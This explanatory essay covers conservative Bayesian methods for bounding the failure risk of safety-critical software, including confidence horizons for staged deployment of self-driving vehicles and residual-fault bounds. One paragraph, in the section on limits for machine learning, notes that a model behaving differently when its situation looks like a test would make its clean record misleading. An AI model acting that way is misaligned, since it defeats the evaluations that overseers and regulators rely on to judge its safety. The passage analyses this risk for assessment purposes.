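Multiplying the pfds of the two channels in a 1-out-of-2 system is wrong if the demands that are hard for one channel are also hard for the other. In *PODS*, Bishop, Esp and colleagues reviewed their 1980s experiment, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for a simple reactor protection system. The faults left in the finished programs came mostly from the shared specification, and having separate teams does little to protect against mistakes in it. In a comparable German experiment, the specification accounted for only 12 of the 104 faults found, but for 10 of the 18 left after acceptance testing.

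Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2014), in *A conservative bound for the probability of failure*, consider the case where one channel contains software and the other is only hardware. Engineers can usually estimate how often the hardware fails on each class of demand, but they have only an average for the software. So Bishop and colleagues assume that the software's failures fall where the hardware is weakest, assigning as much software failure as possible to the worst class, then the next worst, until they have accounted for the whole average.

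Suppose one demand in a thousand occurs during an earthquake, and the hardware channel fails on 10% of those demands and on one in 100,000 of the others. Its average probability of failure on demand (pfd) is about 0.00011. If the software's pfd is 0.001, multiplying the two gives a probability of about one in nine million that both channels fail on a given demand. But the software might fail in every earthquake and at no other time, which also averages 0.001. Both channels would then fail on one demand in ten thousand, roughly nine hundred times the multiplied figure.

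Sometimes testers can't test the whole system, only its components. In 2020 Bishop and Povyakalo published a bound for this case that doesn't assume the components fail independently. It has the same form as the rule of thumb for whole systems, ln(1/α)/N, but N is the smallest total number of tests on any set of components whose joint failure would make the system fail. For a 1-out-of-2 system, N is the total for both channels, so 3,000 component tests give the same bound as 3,000 tests of the whole system.

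When three channels vote and two must be right, the bound is weaker for different programs than for identical ones. After 1,000 failure-free tests of each program, three identical programs support a pfd of 0.001 at 95% confidence, while three different programs support only 0.0015. Identical programs fail on the same inputs, so all 3,000 tests count. With different programs, two might share a fault that the third lacks, and only the 2,000 tests on those two could have revealed it. Diversity may well make the system safer, but the bound doesn't include this benefit because nobody can yet say how rarely different programs fail together.

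### How far to trust the word "conservative"

According to the 2011 paper, the set of beliefs that is the worst case for one measure may not be the worst case for another. The paper's bound applies to the next demand, so an assessor who wants the probability of surviving the next thousand demands has to search for the worst case again.

Zhao and colleagues showed that ignoring this warning leads to optimistic errors. For average risk per mile, the worst case is that the car is quite dangerous and has been lucky, but for whether the car beats the human rate, the worst case is that it only just misses, because clean miles are weak evidence against such a car. With their 90% prior and ten million clean miles, the correct worst case gives 91% confidence that the car is as safe as a human. Using the worst case for average risk instead gives 96%, so the car would pass a 95% test that it should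 fail.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe conservatism in this method as "relative, not absolute". It depends on the claim, the evidence, the justified beliefs and the statistical model. In August 2026 the same two researchers, who work at Bishop's university, showed how much the result can depend on the evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a self-driving car that decides whether to allow a manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, and many logs would record only that it failed.

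In their example, the assessor begins 90% confident that the monitor errs at most about once in nine billion decisions. As long as the monitor makes no errors, the level of detail in the log makes no difference. Then, after about 900 billion correct decisions, it makes one. Restoring the assessor's 95% confidence in the original bound takes about ten billion more correct decisions if the log does not record which kind of error it was, and about ten trillion if it does. At ten decisions a second, one car would have to drive for about thirty years in the first case and about thirty thousand in the second.

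An assessor who knows whether an error was a missed danger or a false alarm requires more evidence than one who knows only that an error occurred. A good monitor might almost never miss a danger and make nearly all its errors as false alarms, in which case a single missed danger is strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. Salako and Muhammad assume that even a good monitor makes each kind of error at least once in 10¹⁵ decisions. This minimum rate is somewhat arbitrary, but raising it a thousandfold would cut the extra evidence required by only a little more than half. Without a minimum for each kind of error, confidence would fall to zero after one failure, and no further success could restore it.

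An assessor whose log records only the number of errors, not their types, can still make a conservative claim by calculating the confidence for every possible mix of errors and using the lowest. After two errors, for example, the assessor would check two missed dangers, two false alarms, and one of each.

Salako and Muhammad also tested the assumption that successive decisions are independent. In their example, if the assessor has any doubt about this assumption, the worst-case confidence rises at first as decisions without failure accumulate, then falls towards zero, because a very long run without failure starts to suggest a long spell of easy conditions.

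## Deciding how far to deploy a system that uses machine learning

Someone who has to approve a new vehicle can approve one limited stage of operation at a time, without proof that the vehicle will be safe throughout its life. For each stage, they need to judge only how likely the vehicle is to complete it without a mishap, such as an accident caused by its self-driving function. If the stage passes safely, the record supports a longer one. Starting small is already common practice, but intuition is a poor guide to how fast to expand. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked out how long each stage can be.

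### The confidence horizon

The assessor begins with a prior confidence P that the system has no dangerous fault, in which case it will never cause a mishap. The remaining belief, 1 − P, covers systems that do have a fault, and the assessor need not say how often they would fail. Let u be the chance that a faulty system would have survived all the operation so far, and k the ratio of future to past operation. A faulty system would then survive the next stage with probability uᵏ. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a mishap in that stage is

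(1 − P)u(1 − uᵏ) / (P + (1 − P)u)

The conservative answer is the largest value of this expression for any u between 0 and 1.

With P = 0.9 and k = 5, the largest value is 0.06, which occurs when u is about 0.69. A faulty system with that u would probably have had no mishap yet, but would have an 84% chance of one in the next stage. The clean record lowers the chance that the system is faulty only from 10% to about 7%.

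The result is 94% confidence of no mishap. A regulator who insists on 95% must either start from a P of 0.92 or approve only three times the past operation. Bishop and his co-authors call the amount of future operation that meets the required confidence the confidence horizon. They calculated the prior confidence that different horizons need:

| Future operation as a multiple of past operation | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
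|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

To cover a future period a hundred times as long as past operation, the assessor must already have nearly all the confidence the regulator wants, so the operating record adds almost nothing. For a very short period, even an assessor who thinks the system is probably faulty can be 95% confident that it will cause no mishap. The total risk can't keep growing indefinitely from stage to stage, because the chance that the system ever causes a mishap is at most 1 − P.

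### Growing fleets

The horizon is an amount of operation, such as a number of vehicle-months, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner. If k is 5 and the fleet stays the same size, each year of safe operation gives enough confidence for five more. After five safe years, the operator of a fleet with a planned life of thirty years has enough confidence for the remaining twenty-five.

If the fleet grows at a steady rate from nothing, its total operation grows with the square of time. Reaching six times the present total takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long as reaching the present total, so one safe year supports only about 1.45 more. The production rate makes no difference as long as it is constant. If the manufacturer quadruples production after five years, the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes three years to recover.

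Bishop and colleagues also work through the example of a fleet for a closed site, such as self-driving trucks in a mine. If five trucks run for two years and the manufacturer then adds ten a month, the horizon falls to about ten months. If the manufacturer adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about fifteen months. A regulator who finds ten months too short can therefore ask for slower production instead of more testing.

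Bishop and his co-authors use an approximation for cars on public roads, because nobody could credibly claim that such a car has no faults. Suppose there is 80% confidence that the car causes at most one accident in a hundred million kilometres. A test fleet whose cars each drive 10,000 kilometres a month covers a million kilometres in 100 vehicle-months. Cars at the claimed limit would have a 1% chance of an accident over that distance, which is small enough to ignore at first. The assessor can therefore treat the 80% as confidence in a faultless car. If the regulator requires 90% confidence of no mishap, k is 3.

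One car drives for a month, then three cars, then nine. Together they complete 13 vehicle-months, which gives a horizon of 39 vehicle-months, or 4.3 months for nine cars. (At one point the paper describes this risk as a "probability of mishap at most 90%", a slip for at least a 90% probability of no mishap.)

The calculation does not justify the first month of deployment. With no driving record, the worst-case chance of an accident equals the initial doubt, 20%, which is twice what the regulator accepts. That month needs another safeguard, such as a human driver ready to take over. The approximation also fails once the fleet is large. A thousand cars would cover ten million kilometres in a month, and at the claimed limit they would have about a 10% chance of an accident in that month alone. Even with a clean record, the developer would then need better evidence for the limit itself, for example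 from more simulated driving.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, use the same reasoning to explain airliner certification. Without other information, n hours without a failure give only an even chance of another n hours without one. But if an assessor starts out 95% confident that the aircraft's systems have no critical fault, the same record makes another 10n hours without a critical failure likely. By the formula above, the worst-case chance of such a failure in that time is under 4%. Since the first few aircraft need assurance only for their first few months, Bloomfield and Rushby think 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to begin service. They expect the 95% confidence to come from a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which is hard to claim for a trained network.

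### Limits for machine learning

Bishop and his co-authors think a high P is more plausible for a simple safety monitor than for the driving functions it checks. Engineers might be able to verify a monitor well enough for use in a mine or factory, where it may only have to detect a fixed obstacle and brake. Public roads present more kinds of danger than a simple monitor can recognise, and a monitor that braked for every possible hazard would make journeys too slow for customers.

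The past record is a guide to the future only if the vehicle and its use stay the same. Operators of closed sites avoid changing critical systems for this reason, but developers of road cars update them often, and traffic changes as more cars drive themselves. Bishop and colleagues say the old record can still count if the developer shows convincingly that each change left the car at least as safe as before. This is hard to show for a retrained network, because training that improves its driving in one situation can make it worse in another.

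A model that behaves differently when its situation looks like a test would break the same condition, though Bishop and his co-authors do not discuss this case. Its clean record would come from situations that look like tests, but the assessor would be using that record to predict behaviour in situations that do not. More tests of the same kind would not make the record more relevant to those situations.

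A single mishap also destroys all the confidence, because it proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues argue that this is reasonable early in operation. A car that meets a target of one serious accident per 100 million kilometres has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident in its first 100,000 kilometres, so an accident that early is a strong warning. But the chance rises to about 10% by 10 million kilometres and about 50% by 70 million. Even a successful road car will eventually have an accident, and its developer will then need another method.

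### Residual faults after long use

Bishop and Bloomfield published a bound in 1996 that allows for failures if someone fixes the faults that caused them. The assessor needs only an estimate of N, the number of residual faults when the system enters service. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, explain the bound as follows.

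A fault that causes failures at a rate λ has a chance e^(−λT) of remaining hidden through T hours of use. If it does, it goes on causing failures at the rate λ, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is

λe^(−λT)

As in the 2011 calculation for doubtful claims, the worst case lies between the extremes. A fault contributes most to the expected failure rate when λ is 1/T, and its contribution is then 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. The expected failure rate from all N faults is therefore at most N/(eT).

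With ten faults, the bound is 0.0037 failures per hour after 1,000 hours of use and a tenth of that after 10,000 hours. The 2011 result has the same form, with the doubt in place of the number of faults.

The bound is an average, and a particular system can do worse. Bishop and Bloomfield also calculated the worst-case chance of a system running for a further period without a failure. A system that began with one fault has at least a 75% chance of running without a failure for as long as it already has. With ten initial faults, that minimum falls to about 6%.

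The bound assumes that the pattern of use stays the same, that the faults cause separate failures, and that each fault is repaired immediately after its first failure without changing the other faults. If a fault causes d failures before anyone fixes it, the bound becomes Nd/(eT). Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, warns that the bound does not carry over when use changes in a major way, such as when a system moves from development testing to service. According to a summary on Adelard's website, the 1996 paper found that the bound appeared to agree with a range of industrial and experimental data.

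The result then depends on N, the number of faults that remain. In *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments* (2002), Bloomfield and Guerra estimate N from the development process by assuming how many faults each stage creates and what share of them each review or test catches. If programmers make 20 errors in a thousand lines and three successive checks each catch 70% of the errors that reach them, about half an error remains. If each check catches only 30%, nearly seven remain. Both rates are realistic, since design and code reviews at the company they studied caught about 30% of faults, while most published industry figures were 70% to 90%. Bloomfield and Guerra warn that "a conservative model does not necessarily give conservative results".

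Another way is to measure how much of the program the tests exercised. In *Estimating PLC logic program reliability*, Bishop tried this on an industrial machine's control logic, in which tests had found six faults. The customer's tests had covered 195 of 236 combinations of inputs and outputs, leaving 17.4% untested. If the share of faults remaining equalled the untested share, about one fault would be left. Bishop used a curve that fitted the data better and estimated 0.26 remaining faults, which he read as at least a 74% chance that none remained. Choosing this curve, which he had fitted to the same six faults, thus changed the estimate fourfold.

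Neither method is easy to apply to a trained network. Its developers do not write its behaviour line by line, so there is no error rate per thousand lines to start from. Measuring which parts the tests exercised is less informative when most of the network takes part in every decision. It is also unclear what counts as one fault. If a car fails to recognise pedestrians in several kinds of poor light, an assessor might count one fault or twenty, and the bound would change in proportion.

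### Proven-in-use claims

Suppliers often argue that a product is "proven in use" because it has worked well for years elsewhere. The residual-fault bound partly supports this, since the expected failure rate must fall as use accumulates. But Bishop and colleagues point out in their work on bought-in software that a new version with new functions also brings new faults, which have had little time to show up.

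Suppose a product began with ten faults and has run for a million hours. The upper bound on its failure rate is about 3.7 failures per million hours. An upgrade then adds two faults, and the new version runs for 1,000 hours. The bound for those two faults alone is about 740 failures per million hours, two hundred times higher. The million hours is the wrong figure for a supplier to quote, because most of that experience came before the new faults existed. Bishop and colleagues conclude that the reliability of a continually changing product does not grow overall and may decline.

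IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), writing without Bishop in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think this could reasonably be called too strict. Small changes can radically reduce reliability but rarely do, so the old version's record is still relevant, though less so. They propose that the assessor estimate the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one, based on how often similar changes have reduced reliability. This seems the better approach where such a history exists. When a self-driving car's neural network is retrained, the assessor would need a record of how earlier retraining affected reliability, because ordinary software repairs are a poor guide.

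### Whether the software has to be ultra-reliable

Realistic testing of software before it enters service can usually show only that it fails no more than about once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours. Bishop calculated in 2013 that if every critical system on an airliner failed once in 10,000 hours, and every failure caused a crash, there would be about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number from all causes was around forty. He argued that part of the difference could arise because the rest of the aircraft usually prevents a failure from causing an accident, and engineers then try to remove the fault.

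If each failure leads to a successful repair with probability p_fix, a fault causes 1/p_fix failures on average before it is gone. If each failure causes an accident with probability p_acc, then N dangerous faults cause at most

N × p_acc / p_fix

accidents, on average, over the whole life of the fleet. The failure rate does not appear in the formula. A fault that causes frequent failures uses up its allowance sooner, but the expected total is the same. This holds exactly only if the operator grounds the fleet after each failure until engineers have finished the attempted repair.

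In Bishop's example, an avionics unit has one dangerous fault, p_fix is 0.1 and p_acc is 0.001. The expected totals over the fleet's lifetime are then ten failures and 0.01 accidents. If the aircraft keep flying during repairs that take three months, the expected number of accidents rises to 0.021, but there is still about a 98% chance that the fault never causes an accident.

Bishop divides the 0.021 by 16 million hours of use to get 1.3 accidents per billion hours, close to the aviation target of one. But he assumes that the maker sells ten units a month for five years and that each is in use 60% of the time, which gives only about 8 million hours. The rate should therefore be about 2.7 accidents per billion hours. That is still nearly forty times better than mitigation alone would achieve, but it is further from the target than Bishop's figure.

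Certification bodies do not accept this kind of argument. The formula limits accidents over the fleet's lifetime, but early passengers may face a much higher risk than later ones. In the example, the accident rate at the start could be a hundred times the target. Bishop therefore suggests using the argument to support a main claim that the critical code has no faults. In a 2016 mailing-list post, *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*, he reduced the argument to three conditions. The wider system must have some fallback, there must be few dangerous faults, and engineers must be fairly likely to fix those they find. His argument was about conventional software, and each condition is harder to meet for a learned component.

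An aircraft's fallback includes standby systems and a pilot. Bishop thinks backup software of a different design can prevent at most 99 accidents in 100, and that human intervention under stress may prevent nine in ten of the rest, which gives a p_acc of 0.001. A driverless car has no pilot, so its p_acc might be 0.01, which would make the expected number of accidents ten times higher. A separate monitor helps, but Bishop and his co-authors wrote in 2022 that nobody can estimate its effectiveness independently of the particular vehicle.

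The example also assumes that only one dangerous fault remains after thorough testing and analysis of the code. Nobody has a comparable basis for estimating the number of dangerous faults in a trained network. With a hundred faults and no pilot, the same formula gives ten accidents instead of 0.01.

Not every failure has to lead to a successful repair, and in Bishop's example only one in ten does. But the formula assumes that repairs never add new faults. If retraining removes one dangerous behaviour and introduces another, the number of faults, N, never falls, and accidents continue for as long as the fleet is on the road.
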